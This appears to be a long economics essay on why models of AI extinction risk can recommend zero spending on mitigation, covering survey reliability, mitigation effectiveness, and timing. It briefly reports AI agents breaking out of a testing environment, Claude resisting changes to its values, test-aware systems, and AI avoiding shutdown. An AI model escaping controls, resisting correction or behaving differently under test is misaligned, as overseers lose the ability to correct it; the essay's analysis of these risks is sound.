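Lashkari's discussion of Jones's paper lists several reasons to distrust the AI Impacts survey and quotes two of its critics. One of them, the author Nirit Weiss-Blatt, calls the survey part of a "well-funded panic campaign" by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time and often treats AI as a major danger. Her criticism gives readers reason to ask whether researchers worried about AI were more likely to take part.

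The response rate was low enough that the true median could be well below the survey's. In 2023, about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and about half of those respondents gave an answer of 5% or more. So only 7% or 8% of the people contacted are known to have held that view. If everyone else thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. The response rate in the latest round was even lower, at 10%.

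Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they are worried about it.

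This reply deals well with the concern that worried people chose to take part, but less well with the concern that dismissive people declined. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their refusal. Only twelve did, which is too few to settle the matter. Two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. On funding, Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

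Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains in Lashkari's slides that many questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Such framing could make extinction seem more plausible to respondents. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction, and that different wordings of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But those wordings were similar, so we can't infer from them how people would answer a very different question.

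Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. The result supports Lashkari's concern about *probability compression*, the tendency to overstate very small probabilities and understate very large ones.

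Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She knows of only one case where the effect has appeared, and says that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The lightning example may also have lowered answers by suggesting that tiny numbers were appropriate. Still, a much smaller overstatement would be enough to affect the spending decision. If respondents who wrote 10% overstated their real beliefs fivefold, the median would be 2%, below the 2.4% threshold.

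Lashkari also mentions overconfidence and the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The warnings and AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 can't have influenced a survey from December 2024, although films and earlier news coverage could have. On overconfidence, Grace concedes that because the experts disagree so widely, "they must each be fairly inaccurate on average".

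She also concedes that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. This helps the first reading more, because Jones's model covers only extinction. If only a fifth of the latest median referred to extinction, the forecast would again be 2% instead of 10%. A 2% risk would be too low to justify spending if every year of cost is counted, but well above the 0.24% threshold of the published formula.

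These objections are good reasons not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement, but they aren't evidence that the baseline risk, δ0, is below 0.24%. Forecasts tend to understate δ0 because they are predictions about a world that takes some precautions. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives the first reading better support, particularly if every year of cost counts, but it has the same problem.

### What to do if the risk is tiny

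If the first reading is correct, society has little reason to pay for a dedicated programme now. How small the risk has to be depends on what is at stake. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who acts for the whole of humanity and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. In Jones's model, modest altruism lowers the two thresholds to about 0.08% and 0.8%, both still above LeCun's estimate.

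A low risk can also increase, and the recommended budget rises steeply once the risk passes the threshold. Jones's model sets one level of spending for the whole risky period, so someone who chose zero would have to rerun the model whenever the evidence changed.

Xing's argument would be weaker if an AI system completed difficult laboratory work without expert help, and the argument from institutions would be weaker if one system defeated several supposedly independent safeguards at once. NDTV notes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company. The incident is evidence about how well safeguards hold, though it was far from an attempt to cause extinction.

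Changes in expert opinion are weaker evidence because experts can influence one another, but they are still worth following when they come with reasons that others can check. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Monitoring such signs also costs money, though far less than a full mitigation programme.

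## The second reading: spending would not reduce the risk

Someone can also recommend spending nothing while believing that the danger is grave, as in case C. On this reading, spending would reduce the risk too little to be worth the money.

Jones's model provides a threshold for "too little." Remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption in the model, so the first dollars are worth spending if they lower the probability of extinction by more than 1/122, or 0.82 percentage points, for each year's worth of GDP spent. This threshold counts every year of cost, while the published formula gives a threshold of 0.08 points. For the United States, with a GDP of about $29 trillion, the higher threshold is about three chances in ten million for each billion dollars, whatever the baseline risk.

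### Why money might not buy safety

Most engineering becomes safer through trial and error. The aviation industry studies crashes and changes its designs, and a larger budget pays for more tests and better investigations. Growiec and Prettner, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this process fails for an AI system powerful enough to take over critical decisions. With almost any goal, such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off or reprogrammed. People therefore have to solve *alignment*, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with human flourishing, before they lose control, because no amount of spending would give them a second attempt.

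Money may not help much with the first attempt either. Developers have to specify what people value, but people don't fully know this, especially for a world transformed by new technology. A measurable stand-in such as GDP tends to stop tracking the real aim once a powerful system pursues it. Even if developers choose the objective well, the system may acquire a different goal in training. Hiring more researchers helps only if a larger staff can solve the problem in time. If the work takes thirty years because each result depends on earlier ones, tripling the staff won't finish it in ten.

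Growiec and Prettner are also pessimistic about existing methods. They claim there is a consensus that reinforcement learning from human feedback will not work for such powerful systems. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The industry's main plan is to have each generation of AI help train and supervise a slightly more capable one, but OpenAI has dismantled the team it set up to pursue this. Growiec and Prettner also cite a 2024 observation that Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values.

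Whether spending would reduce the risk depends largely on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. The argument about the first attempt rules out learning from a system that has already taken over, but researchers can still study failures in systems that are too weak to do so. If their fixes also work on stronger systems, spending could reduce the risk a lot. But the fixes could fail when they matter most if a stronger system behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that nobody can yet say definitively whether alignment is achievable, and that this will depend partly on how much people invest in it.

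### Futile research and other policies

People who think alignment research is futile rarely conclude that nothing would reduce the risk. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, because the danger doesn't arise if nobody builds it. Others whom Growiec and Prettner cite doubt only the current machine learning approach, and want researchers to work on provably safe systems instead.

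Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into steps, which makes it easier to see what each policy could change. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · (p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄)

where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over key decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that a system with good initial goals later goes wrong and can't be corrected. "Doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

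One of their illustrative scenarios has the same name as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It sets p₁ at 0.95 and both p₂ and p₃ at 1, which gives a 95% chance of doom. The other 5% is the chance that nobody builds such a system. If research cannot lower p₃, it cannot reduce the risk, and the mitigable share of the risk (φ) is zero. A halt would lower p₁, and a completely successful one would remove all of the risk.

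The contrast is less extreme in the "radically agnostic" scenario, where all four probabilities are 0.5. The table shows what several programmes would achieve in that scenario if each fully succeeded.

| Programme | Change | Remaining risk | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.8% | None |
| Good goals from the start | p₃ = 0 | 12.5% | One third |
| Systems that stay correctable | p₄ = 0 | 12.5% | One third |
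| Good goals and correctable systems | p₃ = p₄ = 0 | 0% | All |
| Halving the chance that transformative AI arrives | p₁ = 0.25 | 9.4% | Half |
| Preventing takeover | p₂ = 0 | 0% | All |

Giving every system good goals from the start removes only a third of the risk, because those systems can still go wrong later. The probabilities are illustrative, so the exact shares don't matter much. But φ differs between programmes even in the same world, and the effectiveness of spending (ξ) would too. A value of φ or ξ therefore means little unless the programme is specified. Even if the value for research is zero, a halt or a deployment rule may still be worthwhile.

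Jones's model has one φ and one ξ for mitigation in general, and it treats mitigation as a separate purchase that people fund by consuming less. Lashkari questions that separation, pointing out that most of the proposals in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would affect AI development itself. For example, a rule that delays a dangerous system may need little public money. The main loss is the growth that people give up while they wait, and Jones's model leaves out that loss.

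Gilson's popular account of Jones's work describes the task as "diverting money from the AI race to spend on safety research", which combines two ways of reducing risk. The diverted money could pay for research and also slow the race, whereas money from household consumption would only pay for research. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, so redirecting all of it would have covered only a small part of Jones's 15.8%.

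One policy can also change how well another works. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extends Jones's earlier model by allowing society to pause the deployment of advanced AI to work on safety. Suppose a pause gave researchers enough time to raise ξ in case B from 0.1 to 0.2. The first-dollar return on research under the published formula would rise from 0.64 to 1.36, and the model would recommend spending on it. Someone who assessed the research only without a pause would wrongly reject the combination.

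Halting development may also be ineffective. Growiec and Prettner compare the race between AI developers to a game in which no player can credibly commit to stopping, and add that a solution within the United States would fail if China and others didn't cooperate. A halt by one country could then have a mitigable share close to zero while a halt by every leading developer had a large one, so the description of a programme has to include who takes part.

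Doubt that research can reduce the risk can also be a reason not to build the technology. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year, and a planner acting for humanity would still refuse it if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28%. If research couldn't bring the risk below that level, the planner would spend nothing on research and would not build the technology.

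### A precedent from information security

Economists described the second reading long before Jones, in a setting with much lower stakes. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect data such as a customer list. They found that a firm may be right to spend nothing on both its least vulnerable and its most vulnerable data.

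In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of a breach. One of the two formulas they study for this is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. The slope of this curve at *z* = 0 is α · v · ln(v), which is negative because spending lowers the probability. Multiplying its size by L gives the return on the first dollar:

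R = −v · ln(v) · αL

The firm should spend nothing if R is at or below 1. The term −*v* · ln(*v*) is close to zero when *v* is near 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.37, when *v* is also about 0.37. Gordon and Loeb give an example in a footnote where α is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, so αL is 4. Spending is then worthwhile only if *v* is between about 0.12 and 0.70.

With these values, each $100,000 multiplies the probability of a breach by *v*. For data with a vulnerability of 0.9, the first $100,000 lowers the probability from 90% to 81%, which saves the firm only $36,000 on average. For data with a vulnerability of 0.05, the same sum removes nearly all of the risk, but the expected loss was only $20,000 to begin with.

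| Vulnerability (v) | Expected loss without protection | First-dollar return | Best spending | Remaining breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20,000 | 0.60 | Zero | 5% |
| 0.37 | $148,000 | 1.47 | $38,900 | 25% |
| 0.90 | $360,000 | 0.38 | Zero | 90% |

Someone who saw only the security budget couldn't tell the safest data from the most exposed. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and business contacts may know about the sale that keeping it even partly secret would cost more than it was worth. They conclude that the firm should consider how much spending reduces the expected loss rather than the size of the loss.

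The formula can be rewritten as v · exp(αz · ln(v)), which is Jones's curve with a mitigable share of 1. The proportion of the risk that each dollar removes falls towards zero as *v* approaches 1, so the most exposed data are also the hardest to protect. Jones's simulation has no such link between risk and effectiveness, because it varies them separately.

The result that it is best to spend nothing at high vulnerability depends on the choice of curve. Gordon and Loeb's other formula is v/(αz + 1)^β, in which protection doesn't become harder as vulnerability rises. With the same values of α and L, and β set to 1, the best amount to spend on the data with a vulnerability of 0.9 is about $89,700 instead of zero.

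Under both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, but they left open whether this cap was general. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that the cap also depends on the choice of formula. It constructs a curve that meets all their conditions and justifies spending close to 50%. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure approaches 100%. Willemson also sees "no reason to assume" that either of their formulas describes any real case. The same caution applies to Jones's curve, since nobody has observed how extinction risk responds to money.

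Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model and say it isn't meant for national or public assets. A firm that leaves one set of data exposed can spend the money protecting another, or it can delete the data. Humanity has nothing comparable to protect instead, and its closest equivalent to deleting the data is not building the most dangerous systems.

### A model in which zero can only mean low stakes

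Some later models leave out how effective spending is, so a recommendation to spend nothing has only one explanation in them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's approach to a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on securing it. More capable AI gets access to more of the firm's data and systems, so a breach does more damage.

The firm deploys an amount α of AI (a different α from Gordon and Loeb's) and spends *d* on defence. An attacker succeeds with probability α/(α + d) and causes damage of λαθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the severity of a breach. The first dollar of defence lowers the expected loss by λθ dollars, so the firm spends nothing on defence when λθ is at or below 1. Choi says that the combined effect of capability and severity is then "too small to justify dedicated defensive expenditure".

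That explanation is right for Choi's model, but only because the effectiveness of defence is fixed in it. If we multiply *d* by an effectiveness factor *e*, the probability becomes α/(α + ed), and the condition for spending nothing becomes eλθ ≤ 1. A firm whose stakes are twice the level at which defence becomes worthwhile in the original model (λθ = 2) would then spend nothing if its defences were at most half as effective as Choi assumes. People who use a model without such a factor will interpret every recommendation to spend nothing as a sign of safety.

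Choi notes that with a budget of zero, the added exposure from AI is completely undefended. The firm still responds to the danger by deploying less AI. Suppose θ is 1, λ is 0.8, and the gains from good organisation, which Choi calls μ, are 1. The firm would deploy 2 units of AI without the security risk. With the risk, it deploys 1.2 units, or 40% less, and still spends nothing on defence.

### Willingness to pay for a certain cure

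Growiec and Prettner rule out the second reading in a different way. They ask how much of its consumption humanity would give up every year, forever, to avoid the risk from transformative AI. Their low-risk case assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance that a well-aligned system causes extinction after 50 years. In that case, humanity would give up at least 10% of its consumption, and the share ranges from 12% to 98% across the growth and discount rates they try.

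The calculation compares a world with the risk to one where a good outcome is certain, so it assumes that the payment removes all of the risk. The mitigable share is therefore 1, and effectiveness can't be low. The resulting 12% is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely. That figure would fall to about 0.6% if a programme removed only a twentieth of the risk, and to zero if the programme removed none.

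Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that there is "colossal" underinvestment in AI safety. That conclusion doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone, and it is difficult to reconcile with their own reasons for thinking that alignment is hard. They would also need to show that extra spending reduces the risk enough to justify its cost.

The risk in the low-risk case is also higher than they suggest. They associate it with LeCun's estimate of below 0.01%, but the two 1% chances add up to about 2%. The calculation starts when AI takes over, and their LeCun scenario gives only a 0.5% chance of that happening. The planner is therefore paying to remove a risk about 200 times as large as the one in that scenario.

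Jones is more careful on this point. His abstract makes the case for spending conditional on "the effectiveness of such investment". Lashkari's slides show how much the justified amount depends on that effectiveness. They multiply the $100,000 per person by the elasticity from Jones's rough calculation. An elasticity of 0.1 would justify spending $10,000 per person, and one of 0.01, which has two question marks above it in the slides, would justify only $1,000.

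### What the evidence on effectiveness measures

The evidence on how much spending reduces the risk is weaker than the evidence on the size of the risk. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four probabilities in their formula, so they cannot say which step a programme should target. The MIT Delphi study came closer by collecting estimates for each catastrophe with and without mitigation. But its question didn't specify a budget for the mitigation, so the difference between the two estimates is neither φ nor ξ.

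Donors who fund work on existential risk sometimes measure its effectiveness in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per billion dollars. Informal estimates, which cover work on institutions as well as AI, have ranged from about one basis point to about a hundred. The threshold in Jones's model, counting every year of cost, is about 0.003 basis points per billion dollars. Even the lowest estimate is more than 300 times as high.

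These numbers are guesses, and people who produce them have warned against relying on the absolute values. They also can't hold for large budgets. At one basis point per billion, $100 billion would remove one percentage point, which is all of Jones's baseline risk. If the estimates are roughly right for the first billion, returns must fall very quickly afterwards.

Jones's curve can't represent such a steep start, because ξ determines both the effect of spending a whole year's GDP and the effect of the first dollar. Suppose $10 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points and further spending would achieve nothing. Each dollar would return about $3.50, so the programme would be worth funding. With a baseline risk of 1%, φ would be 0.001. Even with ξ at 0.99, the top of Jones's range, the corrected formula gives a return of about half a cent per dollar, so the model's optimal spending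 is zero. The model can therefore give an optimum of zero even when a cheap programme that removes a small part of the risk is worth funding.

Small programmes can also achieve nothing or do harm. For example, a technique that makes AI easier to control might persuade companies to deploy AI sooner, but in Jones's model spending never raises the risk. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, an 8% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 2% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is six in ten million, which is twice the bar. If the chance of harm were 6%, the expected reduction would be two in ten million, and the programme wouldn't be worth funding.

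Laboratory results are better measured, but their link to extinction is less direct. Researchers have measured one failure, Claude's resistance to changes to its values, and can test whether a new training method reduces it. Suppose a method removed 90% of this resistance in tests. Estimating φ from that result would require judging how much of the extinction risk comes from this kind of failure and how likely the method is to work on much stronger systems. If those judgments were 20% and 50%, the method would remove about 9% of the risk. Estimating ξ would also require knowing how much more such research a year's GDP could buy.

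A survey could supply the missing numbers by asking experts to estimate the probability of extinction if society spent nothing on a named programme, if it spent one year's GDP, and if it could spend without limit. Answers of 10%, 9% and 6% would imply that φ is 0.4 and ξ is 0.25. With every year of cost counted, the first-dollar return would be 1.4, so the programme would be worth funding. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show whether someone who recommends spending nothing thinks the risk is negligible or the programme is ineffective.

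## Other reasons a model can recommend zero

Someone who thinks that the risk is substantial and that mitigation works can still calculate that the best budget is zero, because the return on the first dollar also depends on how much survival is worth. Jones's formula leaves out other considerations, such as whether society is too poor to pay for safety, should wait before spending, or would do harm by spending.

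### A low value of survival

In Jones's model, the return on the first dollar spent is proportional to the value of remaining life, so a low enough value leads to a recommendation of zero at any level of risk. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the published formula recommends zero once the value of a statistical life is below about $2.4 million. Jones's simulated range starts higher, at $5 million, but a value within that range can still lead to zero when the other inputs are less favourable. If two people agree that the baseline risk is 0.4% and that half of it is mitigable, the one who values a life at $10 million would spend about 6% of GDP a year, while the one who values it at $5 million would spend nothing. Better evidence about AI wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is only about the value of life.

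Many of Jones's zeros also depend on giving no weight to future people. In his version with modest altruism, Jones counts one future generation as large as the present population and values each newborn twice as much as a 40-year-old, who has already lived about half her life. This lowers the share of zeros from 33.1% to 15.0%. The ranges of the other inputs stay the same, so in more than half of the original zeros, spending is worthwhile for someone who cares about one more generation but not for someone who cares only about the living.

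### Other dangers ahead

Survival is also worth less if another danger is likely to cut it short. Jones's typical person has 30 years left to live after the ten-year risky period. Suppose that from then on she faces an additional 5% chance each year of dying in some other catastrophe. Her expected remaining years fall from 30 to

(1 − exp(−0.05 × 30)) / 0.05 ≈ 15.5

This roughly halves the first-dollar return, from 4.2 to 2.2 under the published formula, or from 0.42 to 0.22 if we count every year of cost. In any case where the original return was between 1 and about 1.9, the recommendation would change from positive spending to zero.

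The effect is larger if the other danger is present from the start. If that danger were 5% a year, she would have a 61% chance of surviving it for the first ten years, and the published return would fall to 1.3. At a little over 6% a year, the return would be below 1, and the best budget for AI risk would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The chance of extinction from AI would still be 1%, but humanity would have a 47% chance of dying from something else within the decade. High total risk can therefore lead to a recommendation of zero.

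Jones says that other existential risks could enter his model through the discount factor, and that small ones would barely change his results. AI itself could also be one of these other risks, if each new generation of systems brought a new risk of extinction instead of the one-time risk in Jones's model.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple example shows why. Suppose every century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect about 1/*r* further centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk lowers the probability of extinction by *r*/10, so the expected gain is

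(r / 10) × (1 / r) = 0.1 centuries

The gain is ten years whether *r* is 20% or 0.2%. A pessimist has more risk to remove, but each percentage point she removes protects a shorter future.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Removing a tenth of the current risk is then worth about 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. A high risk this century therefore strengthens the case for mitigation only if the risk in later centuries is low. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, but even a gain of ten years for all of humanity could be worth a great deal of money.

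A model can also recommend zero because money spent on other dangers comes from the same income. *Averting Catastrophes*, a 2015 paper by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that society shouldn't necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worthwhile on its own. For example, under Jones's utility function, with every year of cost counted and modest altruism, the first dollar spent on AI risk returns $1.27 in benefits. If people had already given up 12% of their income to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, losing another dollar would hurt about 1.3 times as much, and the return would fall just below $1.

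But reducing one danger can also make reducing another more worthwhile. Eliminating the 5% yearly hazard in the earlier example would roughly double the value of surviving AI. A government that evaluates its programmes one at a time could therefore reject two that would be worth funding together.

### Societies too poor to pay for safety

Jones sets income to 1, so his model doesn't compare poor societies with rich ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make that comparison in a model where technology raises both income and the risk of catastrophe. A planner decides how much consumption to give up each year to lower the *hazard rate*, the probability of catastrophe per year. The planner gives up nothing as long as this return is at or below 1:

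R = β · δ · v / (A · u′(A))

Here δ is the hazard rate when nobody gives up any consumption, *v* is the value of civilisation's future, and *A* is the maximum possible consumption. The denominator is the utility lost by giving up a small share of consumption, divided by that share. β (not the discount factor in Jones's model) measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard. In the paper's simulation β is 2, so giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard by 19%.

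Growth raises the return on spending to reduce risk because more advanced technology increases the hazard, a richer future is more worth protecting, and giving up a given share of income hurts less. At the start of the simulation, which represents 1949, a year of life is worth only about 0.8 years of consumption. By the present, it is worth four.

The best sacrifice in the simulation is nevertheless zero today, and neither negligible risk nor ineffective mitigation explains it. Today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline risk. The planner starts spending on safety only about 25 years from now, and today's return is less than half of what would justify any spending. Even under this best policy, the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is about 65%.

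The simulation isn't evidence that the world should spend nothing today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the current hazard to match an often-cited figure and chose the date at which the risk peaks partly to make their graph clear. They acknowledge that a long period with no sacrifice is "potentially unappealing". This period occurs because the first small sacrifice in their model has a limited effect. If the cheapest precautions were extremely productive, some spending would be worthwhile from the beginning.

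Some historical evidence suggests that people give up more for safety as they grow richer. Works in Progress' *securing posterity* compares Covid-19 with the 1918 flu, which was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. Yet American restrictions in 1918 were milder and lasted only a month on average. Wealth isn't the only difference, since people in 1918 couldn't work over the internet or expect a vaccine within a year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to broader trends, including the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy.

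If a model recommends zero because income is low, faster growth may reduce the risk. In the 2024 simulation, jumping ten years ahead along the technology path raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation spends less time in a dangerous state. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". These results apply to technology as a whole, and speeding up only the dangerous technologies could increase the risk.

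Thorstad considers an earlier form of this model the best argument that the current danger is temporary, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that it attributes risk to consumption, when new technology is a more plausible source. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection. Their optimistic result still holds only if a planner responds to the danger as income rises.

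### Waiting for a better moment

A budget of zero this year can be part of a plan to spend heavily later, though not in Jones's model, which has only one spending period. Waiting can be worthwhile if society will learn which methods work. Suppose a method has an even chance of returning $1.60 per dollar and an even chance of returning nothing. Its expected return today is 80 cents per dollar, so the best budget is zero. If a test next year showed that the method worked, the best budget would then be positive.

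Economists have more often studied waiting to adopt a technology. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible, because waiting lets society learn about the harms before it is too late to avoid them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that a slower rollout gives people time to develop safety measures and legal rules, which may be harder once the technology is widely used.

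These arguments for delaying AI don't imply that mitigation should wait too. Extinction is irreversible, so a society that keeps building AI while postponing safety work may lose the chance to use what it learns. If it delays both, it can learn more before it has to accept the risk.

Money can also become more useful with time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a charitable funder preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Unspent money earns a return, and the funder can buy either safety research or influence over AI developers. As preparation increases, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A funder with a small budget may therefore do best to save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the stage where the chance rises quickly.

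Suppose a testing centre costs $1.5 billion and half a centre is useless. A funder with $1 billion can't reduce the risk today, but at 5% interest it could afford the centre in about nine years. Jones's curve rules out this case because it always makes the first dollar spent the most productive.

Saving makes sense only if the money is likely to be spent before AGI arrives. At 5% interest, a dollar becomes $1.05 after a year. If there is a 2% chance that AGI arrives during that year, the saved dollar is worth about $1.03 on average, so waiting is better. If the chance is 10%, it is worth about 95 cents, and the funder should spend it now. This assumes that a dollar buys as much safety next year as this year.

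Cook and Corlouer found that saving was only occasionally the best choice when advanced AI was expected to arrive early. The chance of success had to be low but rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, and the discount rate had to be low. The funder also had to need little influence or be able to buy it later without paying much more.

### The case for spending early

In most of their cases, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year. The highest recommended rate was for a world where safety is hard and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community funding this work was spending at most 3%. These are percentages of a charitable endowment of about $4 billion, so they aren't comparable with Jones's shares of GDP. The recommended rates also depend on guesses by Cook and Corlouer about diminishing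 returns, which the model holds constant over time.

Another argument for spending early is that safety knowledge lasts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from an automated programmer to a system better than the best human experts. What it learns about safety in the first month lowers the danger in every later month, while a discovery in the last month comes too late to lower it much. Gan therefore finds that when computing power for safety work is taken from customer service, the ratio of safety to customer computing power should be higher early on.

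In the main scenario, 5% of the company's computing power goes to safety, and the chance that people permanently lose control is 75%. Moving more computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. In a scenario where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes these numbers as conditional on judgments about risk, not as estimates of the real danger.

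Gan's result contrasts with the growth models, where societies shift towards safety as they get richer. One reason is that the danger in Gan's model ends after a short period, which leaves little time to get rich first. Another is that safety progress depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, regardless of the total. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a 5% share provides eight times as much at the end as at the start. If progress depended on the amount instead, later safety work would accomplish more per month, and the case for starting early would be weaker.

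A society might also spend nothing now and rely on a warning that AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer included such a "fire alarm" in their model and found that it raised the best level of early spending instead of lowering it. A late warning would be little use if money couldn't speed up the research.

### Spending that raises the risk

If mitigation spending increases the danger, the first dollar spent has a negative return, which Jones's formula doesn't allow. Gan notes that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety work can advance capabilities.

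A $1 billion programme could lower the probability of extinction by six in ten million through better safety methods but raise it by nine in ten million by speeding up dangerous capabilities, a net increase of three in ten million. When every year of cost counts, a reduction of that size is worth about $1 billion to the United States in Jones's model. The programme therefore has a return of about −1, because society loses the $1 billion it spends and another $1 billion from the added risk.

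The best budget for this programme is zero only because a budget can't be negative. If someone else were already funding the work, society would gain by paying to stop it, whereas it could safely ignore a programme that merely achieved nothing.

Giving AI companies more money has an uncertain effect on risk, even if they could spend it on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources per company always bring AGI forward in its model. The effect on the risk of doom changes sign at a cutoff, so the same subsidy could make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. A grant restricted to safety work might avoid some of this problem, but a company could respond by moving its own money from safety to capabilities.

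Faster progress can lower the total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of remaining at a given level of technology from the danger of each new advance. If terrorists can make viruses that doctors can't yet stop, for example, moving through that stage quickly reduces the risk. If each advance carries a fixed risk, making the same advances sooner leaves the total unchanged. Acceleration is harmful when it takes away time needed for safety work, as it can in Gan's model. A programme that speeds up AI therefore has a negative return only if the added danger outweighs the safety it provides.

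The table lists possible causes of a zero, including the two covered earlier.

| Cause of the zero | Remaining risk | What should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible baseline risk | Very low | Evidence that the risk is higher |
| Ineffective mitigation | Any level, even near certainty | A more effective programme or policy |
| Low value of survival | Any level | A higher value of life, or concern for future people |
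| Other dangers ahead | High in total, even if the AI risk is small | A reduction in the other dangers |
| Low income | Can be substantial and rising | Higher income, or cheaper precautions |
| Waiting | The full baseline risk until spending begins | Test results, enough savings, or signs that the danger is near |
| Harmful spending | Any level, and higher if the money is spent | A programme without the harmful side effect |

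## What low actual spending reveals

Governments spend very little on preventing human extinction. A small budget, like a zero in a model, can have several causes, so it doesn't show that the people who set it think the risk is negligible. Chevalier provides a good test case in her comment on Jones's paper, where she works out what value of life would justify American spending on asteroid defence.

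### The value of life implied by asteroid defence

Asteroids, like AI, could in the worst case kill people everywhere, so no country can keep the benefits of prevention to itself. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when the DART mission received funding. In 2022, DART changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was big enough to destroy a city.

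Chevalier starts with two probabilities. Each year there is about a 1 in 700,000 chance of an impact that could end civilisation, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a smaller "city-killer". The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she gives a city-killer a 2% chance of landing there. The yearly risk to the country is then

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

She guesses that the programme has permanently halved this risk. That is a reduction of 1.2 in a million per year, or 1.2 in 100,000 over the ten years in Jones's baseline. With a population of 340 million, the expected number of American lives saved is

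340,000,000 × 0.000012 = 4,080

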